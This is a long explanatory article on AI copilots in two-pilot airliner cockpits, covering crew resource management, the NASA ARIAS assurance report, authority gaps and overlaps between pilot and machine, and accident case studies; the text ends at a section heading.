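# Sharing a Cockpit with an AI Copilot: New Failure Modes and the Demand That Automation Never Give Up

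## Two-pilot crews, crew resource management and the AI copilot

An AI copilot is an automated system that does part of the work of an aircraft's second pilot. Airliners today carry two pilots, whom airlines train to work as a team. The aircraft's automation does much of the routine flying but hands control back to the pilots outside its certified envelope, the range of conditions in which its makers have shown regulators that it is safe. Engineers and researchers have studied reduced-crew operations, in which a more capable system would do the work of one of the two pilots for part or all of a flight. In these operations, a person and a machine can fail as a team in ways that two people do not. The machine may also have to keep flying when the remaining pilot is overloaded, absent or mistaken, a demand that a 2018 report written for NASA named "never give up".

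### Two pilots, two roles

The captain commands the flight and the first officer is second in rank, but either can fly the aircraft. One acts as the pilot flying and the other as the pilot monitoring, and they can swap these roles. The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), guidance from the American aviation regulator, defines the pilot flying as the one who controls the aircraft's path at any given time, in the air or on the ground. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations from the intended path, intervenes if necessary, and usually talks to air traffic control.

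The pilot flying is supposed to stay engaged in flying even when the autopilot is on. If another job needs their full attention, they first hand control to the other pilot. The FAA wants this handover to be spoken, with one pilot assigning the role, the other accepting it, and a short briefing on the state of the aircraft. American crews say "your airplane" and "my airplane".

Pilots also follow a script when they intervene. Suppose the aircraft is slightly above the proper descent path to the runway. The pilot monitoring calls "1-dot high", a reading from the instrument that shows the path, and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and does so. If the pilot flying doesn't respond to two such challenges in a row, the airline's procedures may direct the pilot monitoring to announce "I have control, going around", take over as pilot flying and break off the landing. The rule covers both a pilot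 who has collapsed and what the FAA calls subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot may look normal but no longer be doing the job.

Reasons to carry a second pilot include covering for incapacity and sharing the workload, but in an emergency even two people can run short of attention. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes an American Airlines MD-82 whose engine caught fire soon after take-off from St. Louis in 2007. The crew interrupted the engine-fire checklist several times for other tasks, including telling the flight attendants that the aircraft was turning back. This delayed critical steps such as cutting the fuel to the burning engine, and accident investigators partly blamed the delay for the failures that followed in other systems.

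A second pilot also provides a second opinion, which Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* may be the real reason for having two pilots. Most of the time a standard procedure applies and the pilot monitoring agrees at once. When something abnormal happens, the two may need to confer, which a single pilot cannot do.

In a two-pilot crew, monitoring is the job people do worse. The FAA acknowledges in its guidance that people struggle to watch continuously for rare errors, and that lapses happen in quiet periods, from boredom or complacency, as well as in busy ones. This is a fair argument for giving some of the monitoring to a machine.

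### United 173 and what crews learned from it

On 28 December 1978 United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people aboard, was descending towards Portland, Oregon. Like other large jets then, it had a cockpit crew of three: a captain, a first officer and a flight engineer, who managed the aircraft's systems. The first officer was flying. When the landing gear went down, there was a thump, the aircraft yawed to the right, and the indicator lights for the main gear did not come on. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) traced these problems to a corroded part that had let the right-hand gear fall freely and disabled a switch in the indicator circuit. Mechanical indicators on the wings showed that the main gear was down and locked.

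The crew circled for about an hour while they checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. They had entered the holding pattern with about 13,300 pounds of fuel, enough for about an hour at the roughly 220 pounds a minute they were burning. At about 17:49 the gauges showed 5,000 pounds, enough for less than 23 minutes. The captain then planned to land at about 18:05 with 4,000 pounds left, although at the current burn rate the aircraft would have had about 1,500.

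The other two crew members had noticed that fuel was running low. The first officer asked about it several times. When the captain talked about staying up another fifteen minutes, the flight engineer answered that this would "really run us low on fuel here". The captain later sent the engineer back to check on the cabin. The crew did not ask for clearance to land until an engine had stopped for lack of fuel. The other engines then stopped too, and at about 18:15 the aircraft crashed in a wooded suburb some six nautical miles from the airport. Ten people died and 23 were seriously injured.

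The Safety Board found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to keep track of the fuel and respond properly to the crew's remarks about it. It named a contributing cause, the failure of the other two crew members either to grasp how critical the fuel had become or to get their concern across. Their comments were correct but indirect, and the first officer expressed a direct view only after the first engine had failed. The Board also observed that apparently nobody was specifically assigned to monitor the fuel, and it called the accident an example of a recurring breakdown in cockpit teamwork. It recommended that airlines teach captains participative management and train the rest of the crew in assertiveness.

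This and similar accidents led to training in crew resource management, or CRM, the practice by which a flight crew shares tasks, information and decisions. NASA researchers Shively, Lachter and colleagues recount its history in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. As engines and airframes became more reliable, most of the remaining accidents had to do with the crew. A 1979 simulator study suggested that a captain's leadership and communication correlated with the whole crew's performance. Pilots did not much like the first courses, which borrowed heavily from business-school management training and included assessments of personality and leadership style. Over two decades, the emphasis moved to behaviour that an instructor can see and grade during a simulated flight.

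In crew resource management, one pilot is always flying, whatever else is going on. The crew assign tasks aloud so that someone is responsible for each job, such as watching the fuel. A message counts as communicated only once the receiver has responded. A pilot who wants to change an autopilot setting says so first, the other pilot checks the change against the plan, and both watch the result. Trainers call this "verbalize, verify, monitor". When one pilot has too much to do, the other takes over some of the work. A junior pilot with a doubt is expected to voice it and to keep rephrasing it until the other pilot has understood.

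Crew resource management (CRM) assumes that everyone makes mistakes, including the captain, which was a new idea in aviation. Earlier generations of pilots were expected to be nearly perfect and tended to play down their errors. CRM makes the crew responsible for catching an individual's error before it endangers the aircraft.

### What today's automation leaves to the pilots

An airliner already flies itself for long stretches. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a chosen altitude or heading or to follow a programmed route. The autothrottle adjusts the engines' thrust, for example to keep a chosen speed. The flight management computer stores the route and calculates the path along it. Alves and colleagues point out that each of these does a well-defined task, mostly within one subsystem, and that the pilots coordinate them to carry out the flight.

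Qantas Flight 32 shows what integration involves. In 2010, an engine on the Airbus A380 broke apart as the aircraft climbed out of Singapore, and debris damaged systems across the plane. The A380's central monitoring system lists faults and the actions to take for each, but its logic could not take the wider situation into account. According to Mosier and colleagues, the crew worked through its alerts for more than 90 minutes while a fuel leak put the aircraft increasingly out of balance, and the system often directed them to repeat actions they had already taken. Eventually they set the list aside, asked what was still working, and planned the landing from that.

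An AI copilot would have to do some of this joining-up itself. John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, is one of the co-authors of the 2018 NASA report. In slides from the same year, Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, lists what the job would include:

- handling radio communication
- interpreting weather data and adjusting the route
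- the duties of the pilot monitoring
- shared tasks such as setting the flaps and the landing gear
- taxiing
- communicating with the cabin crew, for instance about an evacuation

Alves and colleagues add doing calculations, checking manuals, and troubleshooting with checklists. They also want a system that can question a doubtful command and explain any action the pilot did not order.

Some difficulties are mundane. An airline may load a revised procedure into the system before the pilot has heard of it, or the pilot may have the newer version. Each will then take the other's correct action for a mistake. Alves and colleagues ask whether the system should recognise that the pilot is working from an older manual and defer. They suggest that for a safety-related change it may instead have to tell the pilot about the new instruction, and the pilot would then have to trust that the system's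 data are current.

### The ARIAS report and its four challenges

The 2018 report came out of Assurance Reasoning for Increasingly Autonomous Systems (ARIAS), a NASA-funded project that the avionics maker Honeywell carried out with SRI. "Increasingly autonomous" (IA) is the project's term for systems between today's autopilots and full autonomy, such as an AI copilot. "Assurance" means the argument and evidence used to persuade a regulator that a system is safe. ARIAS aimed to work out which safety requirements arise when a machine takes over part of a human role, and how methods of analysis, system architecture and testing would have to change. It did not build a copilot or propose a particular design.

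In the typical scenario Rushby describes, one pilot on a long two-pilot flight sleeps while the other flies with the help of "the box", which has to be more like a human copilot than a conventional autopilot is. The report identifies four challenges in this arrangement.

**Integration and autonomy.** The system needs knowledge of the whole aircraft and every procedure in a flight, and must track which procedures currently apply. Pilots learn much of this tacitly, from experience. Alves and colleagues see three ways to program it. Engineers could write detailed requirements for each phase of flight, train the system on human pilots' behaviour, or give it a model of a complete flight from which to plan its actions as it goes. They expect the first two to be brittle in unforeseen circumstances, since the system would learn only the emergency procedures included in its training.

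Crew resource management requires the system to take part in the crew's teamwork as a human colleague would. Giving reasons is easier than changing the mind of a pilot who has misread the situation and is sticking to the misreading. Alves and colleagues think that engineers can check some principles automatically, for example that at every moment either the pilot or the system has accepted responsibility for flying. They think that only simulation, experiment and experience can validate productive dialogue between the two.

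Today's automation disconnects when its sensors disagree too much, on the assumption that a pilot will take over. But a lone pilot may be too busy fighting a cockpit fire to take over, so an AI copilot may have to keep flying in conditions it isn't certified for.

**Unconventional implementations.** Current guidelines for airborne software call for predictable, deterministic programs. Machine learning uses training examples in place of written requirements, and it produces a network of numerical weights that engineers cannot inspect as they would ordinary code. The report mentions image classifiers that switch from "stop sign" to "birdcage" when a few pixels change.

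Missing requirements might sound like a problem of paperwork. Rushby shows with some arithmetic why it is more than that. Regulators ask that a catastrophic failure should not occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type, which is about a billion flight hours. Developers can test for perhaps 100,000. A system that has run 100,000 hours without failure has about an even chance of running another 100,000, and a negligible chance of reaching a billion. Testing alone therefore cannot support the claim, and confidence has to come from somewhere else. Rushby writes the probability of surviving *n* hours without a failure as

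$$p_{srv}(n) = p_{nf} + (1 - p_{nf})\,(1 - p_{F|f})^{n}$$

where *p*<sub>nf</sub> is the probability that the software contains no faults at all and *p*<sub>F|f</sub> is the probability that faulty software fails in any given hour. The second term shrinks towards zero as the hours mount up. The first does not depend on *n*, so if close scrutiny of the requirements, design and code justifies 90 per cent confidence that there are no faults, the chance of surviving a billion hours is at least 90 per cent. That is still not enough across a whole industry, because among ten aircraft types one could expect one with faults, and so test flights and early service have to supply evidence about the second term as well. With a learned system the trouble starts earlier. There is no list of requirements and no readable design to scrutinise, and engineers have little from which to estimate *p*<sub>nf</sub>.

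ARIAS's main solution is an independent safe-flight monitor that would check the behaviour of the whole aircraft, including the pilot and AI copilot, against explicit rules.

### Applying CRM to an automated teammate

Shively and colleagues approach the CRM challenge by starting with human crews. They argue that automation is now capable enough to count as a teammate, and that forty years of CRM provide a tested account of how teammates should behave. Their proposal has two main ideas.

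The first is two-way communication. If a passenger falls ill and the flight has to divert, the automation can compare airports for distance, fuel and weather, but the pilot may know which town has the better hospital and needs a way to enter that information. The automation should also display the options it compared, its reasons and its confidence, so that the pilot can judge how far to rely on it.

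The second is the working agreement, modelled on the standard operating procedures that let two pilots who have never met fly together. It specifies in advance who does what in a given situation and when that changes. For example, the automation might be allowed to follow the route on its own unless it detects a hazard, in which case it alerts the pilot and waits for confirmation. An agreement can also set a threshold for raising objections, so that the system does not propose a new route every time the wind shifts.

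Other parts of CRM transfer less easily. Human crews shift work to whoever has spare capacity. An automated teammate could do the same when it detects that the pilot is overloaded, but the pilot would then have to notice the change when they have the least attention to spare. Shively and colleagues suggest using a spoken command or a simple button to reassign work, which lets the pilot choose when it happens. They also assume that the human will remain pilot in command for the foreseeable future, though they allow that the automation might take control if the pilot is incapacitated.

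The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment, but United 173 is a reasonable case to try it on. An automated crew member could have been assigned to monitor the fuel continuously, and would have announced the minutes remaining without softening the message out of deference to the captain. That would solve the problem of crew members only hinting, but a captain could still hear the figure and go on thinking about the landing gear. Shively and colleagues write that automation will not be afraid to speak up, but that how to make sure the human listens needs more research. They wonder what the machine's equivalent of a touch on the shoulder would be.

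### Projects in 2025 and 2026

Companies have recently announced or tested systems that each do part of this job, mostly outside the airline cockpit. The system whose stated aim is closest to the ARIAS scenario is from SyberJet, a business jet maker. Ryan (2026), in *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System*, reports that its new SyberVision avionics will combine six touchscreens with automation designed for single-pilot operations. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, found more than a dozen companies working on AI-related cockpit products. Some are developing for airliner-class and military aircraft, but much of the activity is in general aviation (small private aircraft). Merlin offers its Merlin Pilot as a virtual safety pilot, with autonomous flight as a later goal, and Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras to detect hazards such as other aircraft.

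Airbus UpNext, Airbus's research arm, has finished Optimate, a three-year demonstrator that logged 500 hours of AI-assisted operations on the tarmac, according to Comoglio's *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (2026). In May 2026, Airbus also signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral. The first intended uses are documentation and pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. In military aviation, AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026) reports that Dassault has flown two AI cockpit algorithms on its Rafale fighter as work toward a version planned for the 2030s.

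These trade-press accounts of developers' announcements show that the work is under way, but give little idea of how well any of the systems would perform as a crew member. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is still moving towards specific AI requirements for each domain of aviation, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne, where the agency is based, in September 2026.

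## Failures that appear when a pilot and a machine divide the work

An AI copilot could do each of its tasks well and still make a poor crew member. Two human pilots divide most of their work according to training and procedures, and settle the rest by talking. When a machine takes over one of the roles, its designers have to decide much of this division in advance. If they get it wrong, a task can go undone, or the pilot and machine can work against each other, even though nothing on the aircraft is broken.

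### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Alves and colleagues describe the division of work with four concepts from research by Frank Flemisch and colleagues on control shared between people and machines. A crew member has the ability to do a task if they have the skill, information and controls it requires. They have authority if they have the right or the duty to do it. Control means actually doing the task, and responsibility means answering for the result.

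Lowering the landing gear shows how ability, authority, control and responsibility differ. Both pilots can reach the lever and know how to use it, so both have the ability. The pilot monitoring usually gets the authority when the pilot flying calls for the gear, and has control while moving the lever. The captain is responsible for landing with the wheels down, whoever moved the lever.

Authority, responsibility, control and the ability to do a task should stay consistent with each other. A crew member shouldn't have authority over a task without the information or controls to carry it out, or responsibility for something they can't affect. This is fairly simple with today's automation because the pilots keep authority and responsibility throughout and only temporarily give control to the autopilot. An AI copilot would sometimes be the pilot flying. Authority would then pass back and forth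 between pilot and machine, and either could lose track of who had it.

The abilities of both pilot and machine also change over time. Alves and colleagues point to many recorded incidents in which pilots did not allow for differences between autopilot modes, such as modes that lack the usual protection against exceeding the aircraft's limits. A machine could likewise fail to allow for a pilot's lapses of attention in quiet or busy periods. Alves and colleagues leave open when the system should offer to take on more of the work.

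### Authority gaps

An authority gap occurs when a crew member is supposed to act and doesn't. This can happen because nobody explicitly assigned the task, or because one crew member doesn't realise that the other has changed modes or handed the task back.

Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed while landing at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people suffered serious injuries, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety non-profit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how the crew lost automatic speed control during the approach without noticing.

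The pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected flight level change speed, an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew have set. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle, which caused the autothrottle to switch to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. He then pitched the aircraft down and increased the rate of descent. None of the three pilots (the pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and an observer) noticed that the autothrottle had changed mode.

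From then on, the pilots were again responsible for holding the speed. They had the ability and authority to do it, but none of them did. The probable cause, as the Flight Safety Foundation quotes it, includes the "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" and the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed. The NTSB also found that Boeing's documentation had not adequately described the complexities of the autothrottle and autopilot. In a Flight Safety Foundation article on the investigation, NTSB investigator Bramble also cited the crew's failure to detect the pilot flying's error, a deficiency that the official statement only implies.

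A display showed the autothrottle's mode, but it did not require anyone to accept the accompanying task, as a spoken handover between pilots would. Alves and colleagues suggest that a better system would infer from the pilots' behaviour when they had misunderstood the automation. It would alert them to what they had missed and, if time were short and they did not respond, act on its own.

Tasks can also be missed when people divide the work among themselves. On United 173, apparently nobody was specifically assigned to watch the fuel. *The Effect of Automation on the Frequency of Task Prioritization Errors* (Wilson and Funk, 1998) recounts the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 in the Florida Everglades, which killed 99 people. The crew were preoccupied with a faulty nose gear indicator, and for the last four minutes they did not monitor the flight instruments or notice that they were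 descending. On Asiana 214, by contrast, a machine stopped doing a task that the crew reasonably thought it was still doing. Ordinary automation has therefore already failed in this way, and AI copilots would not introduce the problem. But the more tasks that can pass between pilot and machine, the more chances there are for one to go undone.

### Authority surprises

In an authority surprise, one crew member does something that the others did not expect. Alves and colleagues give the example of an automated system that suddenly changes the aircraft's path. To illustrate poor task management, they also retell an incident in which a captain caused such a surprise himself.

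The crew of a Boeing 737-700 were approaching Jacksonville, Florida, in good visibility and decided to practise an RNAV approach, in which the aircraft follows a programmed series of points. The captain had never flown one, and the first officer had flown only one. They started their turn towards the first point late, so the turn was larger than expected, and soon after, the autopilot reversed direction towards the next point.

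At some point the captain unknowingly disengaged LNAV, the mode that follows the programmed route, and put the autopilot into control wheel steering, in which it holds the attitude the pilot sets with the control wheel. The first officer told him the mode had changed, but he did not respond. They were now off course, descending, and confused about what the aircraft was doing. The captain disconnected the autopilot and kept descending, away from the airport. The first officer told him several times to stop, climb and return to the correct path. They reached about 1,700 feet, where the chart called for 2,600, and set off a ground-proximity warning. An air traffic controller also alerted them. They corrected their flight path and landed by a visual approach.

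The captain had authority over the autopilot and had changed its mode without knowing. He expected the aircraft to keep following the route, but nothing was steering it that way any more. The first officer could see what had happened and followed crew resource management only in part. Under the kind of procedure the FAA describes, two unanswered challenges can be the cue to take over, but the first officer kept repeating the instruction. An AI copilot would have detected the mode change, but it would still have had to get the attention of a captain who was fixated on the new procedure.

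Pilots have dealt with surprises from automation for decades, but an AI copilot would make some of them harder to explain. When an autopilot turns the aircraft unexpectedly, the cause is usually a setting that the pilot can find on the panel or in the programmed route. An AI copilot might turn because of how it assessed weather data that the pilot has not seen. The pilot could also do something the system did not expect, for example by taking back a task that the system's record still assigns to the AI.

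### Authority overlaps

An overlap occurs when two crew members act on the same thing at once because it is unclear who has authority. Alves and colleagues cite envelope protection, software that keeps pilots and automation from exceeding the aircraft's structural and aerodynamic limits. In some incidents it has overridden the crew and either caused the problem or kept them from recovering. At Nagoya in 1994, the first officer of an Airbus pushed the nose down against automation set to climb, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

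A stranger overlap appears in a video of a robot copilot that Aurora Flight Sciences built for ALIAS, a US military research programme. The robot is an arm that works the ordinary cockpit controls. For four seconds, as the arm makes its intended movement, part of it leans on the yoke, pushing the yoke forward and turning it clockwise. The arm is not supposed to touch the yoke at that moment and has no authority over the flight path, but it affects the flight path anyway.

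Alves and colleagues note that a movement like this can disconnect the autopilot, so an overlap can turn into a gap within seconds. At least two airliners have already been lost after somebody bumped the yoke and disengaged the autopilot. The prototype arm was also too slow to be useful, and an arm powerful enough to keep up with a flight could hit the pilot or pin them away from the controls.

To prevent confusion over authority, Alves and colleagues recommend thorough training, clear procedures, and prominent displays of who has control, especially for safety-critical functions. They also suggest lockouts, such as requiring several separate actions before the pilot can override a system that is acting as pilot flying. A lockout guards against accidental overrides, but it slows down a pilot who has good reason to intervene.

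### Disagreements about facts, judgements and plans

A crew can know exactly who is flying and still disagree about what is happening. Bearman, Paletz and colleagues, in *The breakdown of coordinated decision making in distributed systems*, sorted such differences, which they call disconnects, into three types:

- **Informational:** one party has information that the other lacks.
- **Evaluative:** both have the same information but judge it differently.
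- **Operational:** one party does something the other did not expect, or the two have different plans.

Suppose there are thunderstorms ahead. If only the AI copilot has the latest radar picture, it and the pilot have an informational disconnect. If both have the picture but only the pilot thinks the gap between two storms is wide enough to fly through, the disconnect is evaluative. The disconnect becomes operational if the AI copilot starts a turn around the storms while the pilot expects to fly straight.

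Bearman and colleagues studied people working together at a distance, although Alves and colleagues present the research as a study of two-pilot crews. One data set was reports about pilots and air traffic controllers from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary accounts of things that went wrong. The other was transcripts from the Apollo 13 mission. In both, evaluative disconnects were significantly harder to resolve than the other types.

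One likely reason is that sharing information does not resolve evaluative disconnects. A controller can repeat a message that a pilot missed, but repeating it does not help if the pilot heard it and thinks the instruction is unsafe. Bearman and colleagues warn that aviation's move toward giving pilots more information and more responsibility may produce more of these disconnects.

A study of three large Australian wildfires found the opposite pattern and offered another reason. In *Breakdowns in coordinated decision making at and above the incident management team*, Bearman, Grunwald and colleagues (2015) used official inquiries to trace disconnects among the teams that managed the fires. The teams resolved 10 of 11 evaluative disconnects, but only 5 of 32 operational ones and 3 of 41 informational ones. In every evaluative disconnect they resolved, a commanding officer made a decision and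 the others followed it. The researchers suggest that evaluative disconnects are easier to settle in firefighting because the chain of command is clear, whereas pilots and controllers share authority. They call the finding unexpected and want more research on it. Eleven cases is a small sample, but the explanation fits both studies.

People can settle a disagreement and still make the wrong decision, though. In the Kilmore East fire of 2009, which killed 119 people, staff at one control centre drafted a warning and wanted to send it. Their incident controller decided against it because procedure did not allow it. That decision resolved the evaluative disconnect but left an authority gap. The centre expected a second control centre to issue the warning, since the fire was in that centre's area, but the second centre did not do so until much later in the day.

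A captain can also settle an argument by rank, although the captain of United 173 never had to argue. Pilots have held on to a misreading even when colleagues challenged it, as on Air India 855 in 1978. If designers let the pilot win every disagreement with an AI copilot, few evaluative disconnects will stay unresolved, but the crew will lose much of the benefit of a second opinion. If they let the machine win every time, a sound objection from the pilot may have no effect. Both rules will score well on a measure that counts only resolved disagreements.

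Informational disconnects are not new. NASA's *Information Transfer Problems in the Aviation System* found problems in passing on information in more than 70 per cent of 28,000 reports that pilots and controllers submitted between 1976 and 1981. Bearman, Miller and Orasanu (2011) asked five focus groups, which included human-factors experts and research students, about new technologies planned for American air traffic control. Their presentation, *Pilot/Controller Coordinated Decision Making in the Next Generation Air Transportation System*, reports that disconnects may also arise between highly automated systems and the people using them. The groups thought that overconfidence in automation might stop people from raising objections they should raise. These are informed predictions, since the groups discussed the technologies but did not observe anyone using them.

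### How pilot and machine come to hold different information

Some differences between pilot and machine are deliberate. Airliners have separate sensors, displays and controls for their two pilots, so that one fault does not mislead both. Alves and colleagues argue that an AI copilot meant to back up the pilot likewise needs its own sensor inputs and its own means of moving the controls. The pilot and the system may then each have a plausible reading that contradicts the other's.

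Designers may connect the AI copilot to signals that the aircraft's other computers have already processed, because this takes less new equipment. Pilot and machine would then agree more often, but some of that agreement would be no evidence that they were right, because a fault upstream would give both the same wrong value. In their wildfire study, Bearman and colleagues did not count it as a breakdown when two teams shared the same wrong information, because the teams' information did not differ. A crew that relies on disagreement to reveal faults would also miss a fault of this kind.

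The pilot also perceives things that avionics do not measure. People combine smells, noises and vibrations without effort. A machine would need microphones, gas detectors and cameras to do something similar, but it can check every sensor continuously. Even when both use the same data, they may get it at different times. Equipment that intercepts signals on the aircraft's existing data links delays them slightly, and Alves and colleagues say that engineers would have to recheck the total delay for every time-critical signal.

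A pilot and a machine may also be working from different versions of a manual. The tests that Alves and colleagues propose for an AI copilot include an automatic check at start-up that its software and navigation database are current. This would detect outdated software or data, but to detect that a pilot's knowledge is outdated, the system would also need a record of which procedures the pilot had trained on.

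Pilots' training gives them different expectations of automation. Alves and colleagues say that, broadly, Boeing's systems leave the pilot to decide on an action, Airbus's advise the pilot what to do, and McDonnell Douglas's inform the pilot after the action. A pilot who has spent years with one of these philosophies may misread a copilot built on another. Pilot and machine may also describe the same situation differently. People tend to reason about space in rough, qualitative terms, while machines calculate with measurements, so the system has to translate in both directions.

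### A pilot returns to the cockpit

Alves and colleagues give an example that combines several of these problems. The only pilot has left the cockpit while the AI copilot flies an approach. Air traffic control asks for a change of altitude, and the system starts to climb. The pilot comes back, sees the aircraft climbing when it should be descending to land, and asks for control to return to the approach altitude.

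The pilot's request is reasonable given what they know, and the system's climb is also correct. Only the machine received the new instruction, and the pilot experiences this informational disconnect as an authority surprise. If the system hands over control at once, the pilot will return the aircraft to an altitude the controller has just told it to leave, perhaps into the path of other traffic.

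Alves and colleagues therefore argue that the system must detect that the pilot was away or not listening when the controller called, withhold control until it has briefed the pilot, and then agree with the pilot on what to do next. In the terms they borrow from Flemisch, ability includes having the necessary information, so the pilot has lost the ability to fly the approach safely. A sentence or two from the machine can restore that ability.

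A seat sensor could detect that the pilot was absent, but not that a pilot in the seat had missed the call while absorbed in a checklist. The briefing has to be short because the aircraft is close to landing. The pilot may also have information that the system lacks. For example, a pilot who left the cockpit to investigate a smell may have found a fire and come back wanting to land immediately. A system that always gave its briefing first would waste time in that case.

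The pilot might also hear the briefing and still want to descend, perhaps because they suspect the system misheard the controller. The disconnect has then become evaluative, and more explanation may not resolve it. If there is time, the pilot could ask the controller to repeat the instruction.

Human crews face the same situation whenever one pilot comes back from a break, and a remark like "they've sent us back up" usually resolves it. A machine that refuses control to the person in command, even for a few seconds, would be new. A first officer who refused would be relying on their own judgement of the captain and the situation, whereas a designer has to write the rule years earlier without knowing why the pilot will ask for control.

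### Errors in managing tasks

Failures of this kind matter because crews do lose track of their tasks. Alves and colleagues cite a review that found task management errors in 79 of 324 accidents and 231 of 470 incidents, or 23 and 49 per cent. Oregon State University's *Cockpit Task Management* (1997), written by the research group that did the review, gives 76 accidents, which matches the 23 per cent. The researchers counted an error when a crew started or ended a task at the wrong time or for the wrong reason, failed to start or end it at all, or gave it the wrong priority.

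Alves and colleagues describe an incident report from a Q400 turboprop that shows how ordinary these errors can be. The flight had waited an hour for maintenance with passengers on board, and there were thunderstorms around the airport. During the climb, the pilot flying was looking for clear weather on an electronic chart display while the pilot monitoring struggled with a radio frequency. Both forgot to reset their altimeters from the local pressure setting of 29.11 inches of mercury to the standard 29.92. At roughly 1,000 feet per inch, that is an error of about 800 feet. A machine could easily have caught it, but neither pilot noticed until a controller asked for their altitude.

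The review supports only a limited conclusion. To study accidents, the researchers read abstracts of 324 NTSB reports from 1960 to 1989 and excluded those clearly unrelated to task management, such as accidents caused mainly by weather or mechanical failure. They found errors in all 76 that remained. They acknowledge that they cannot say the errors were the sole or even primary causes, but they believe most of the accidents would probably not have happened without them.

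The incidents came from the same voluntary reporting system that Bearman and colleagues used. The researchers first chose reports on engine emergencies and near-collisions with terrain, then added more from the phases of flight around airports because errors seemed common there. The 49 per cent figure therefore describes a sample partly selected for errors. It does not show how often crews make such errors across all flights, or even across all incidents.

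The figures show that overloaded people often drop or delay the wrong task, which is a good reason to want help in the cockpit, especially if one pilot is removed. But all the crews were human, so the figures can't show how often a pilot and an AI copilot would make such errors, or whether the AI would prevent more of them than it caused.

Wilson and Funk compared 210 incident reports from pilots of highly automated airliners with 210 from pilots of traditional ones, looking for cases where a crew attended to a less important task at the expense of a more important one. They found such errors in 28 reports from the automated aircraft and 15 from the traditional ones, a statistically significant difference. To reduce the chance that this difference arose because pilots were new to the automated aircraft, they divided each sample equally among three periods between 1988 and 1993.

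Automation leaves the crew with the old flying tasks and adds the job of managing the automation, which draws on the same limited attention. When the automation behaves oddly, it also takes attention that the pilots need elsewhere. In 1990 an Indian Airlines A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore and 90 people died. The pilots spent their last seconds working out why the aircraft was in a particular descent mode, when they should have been adding power.

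The study counts errors per report, so it can't show that automated aircraft had more errors per flight, and pilots of the two kinds of aircraft may have differed in what they chose to report. The aircraft are also more than thirty years old. Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that a more capable machine will necessarily leave the pilot with less to manage. An AI copilot might handle the radio and the checklists and still take up the pilot's attention whenever the pilot wondered what it was doing.

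Wilson and Funk also observe that automation can enable errors that were previously impossible or very unlikely. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the crew of American Airlines Flight 965 selected "R" in the flight management computer, thinking it stood for Rozo, a nearby beacon. In the computer it stood for Romeo, a beacon 132 miles away near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards it. The crew noticed and turned back, but the aircraft then hit a mountain. Pilots could misunderstand a name before automation, but pilots steering by hand would be very unlikely to fly so far in the wrong direction because of one letter.

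### Listing the ways an exchange can fail

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) of the systems engineering company Synoptix propose a way to find such errors while a system is still being designed. Analysts first draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, showing both as repeating cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They mark every point where something passes from one to the other. For each exchange, they go through a general list of failures, adapt it to the system, and trace each failure to its causes and effects.

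Part of the list concerns the machine's output. The table applies it to a hypothetical AI copilot that recommends where to divert.

| Property | Question to ask | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable answer? | It recommends an airport whose runway is too short |
| Bias | Do the bad answers follow a pattern? | It consistently underrates smaller airports |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same answer? | The pilot asks twice and gets two different airports |
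| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the answer a lot? | A slight shift in the wind reverses the recommendation |
| Uncertainty | Does the system allow for doubtful inputs and report its confidence? | It presents advice based on an old weather report as certain |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually at the edge of the design conditions? | After unusual damage to the aircraft, the advice becomes useless |

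The rest of the list concerns how the person uses the output. They may use it as the designer intended, rely on it where they shouldn't (misuse), ignore it (disuse), or abuse it.

Larwood and colleagues work through a fictional tool that advises air traffic controllers on the order in which aircraft should land. They based the scenario on a 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In their example, the controller can't understand the tool's recommendation in the time available. After this happens a few times, the controller may start ignoring the recommendations or accepting them without understanding them. They trace the problem back to two possible causes. The tool may be working at the edge of the conditions it was designed for, or small changes in its data may keep altering the sequence. One remedy for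 the second cause is to keep the current sequence until a new one is better by a clear margin.

The method would suit a cockpit well enough, since advice that changes too often troubles pilots as much as controllers. Larwood and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete, and they have not tested whether it helps analysts find more problems. The method also starts from the exchanges on the diagram, so it may miss an authority gap that comes from an exchange nobody thought to include, such as a handover that the pilot has to accept. STPA, the hazard analysis that Alves and colleagues favour, covers actions that a crew member fails to take as well as wrong ones.

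## When the pilot or the AI copilot believes something false

A crew can divide its tasks correctly, share all its information and still crash because the person flying is sure of something false. To prevent this, the other crew members must resolve the evaluative disconnect, perhaps within seconds. An AI copilot would have to work out what the pilot believed and change it, while allowing for the chance that the pilot was right and its own data were wrong.

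### Air India 855

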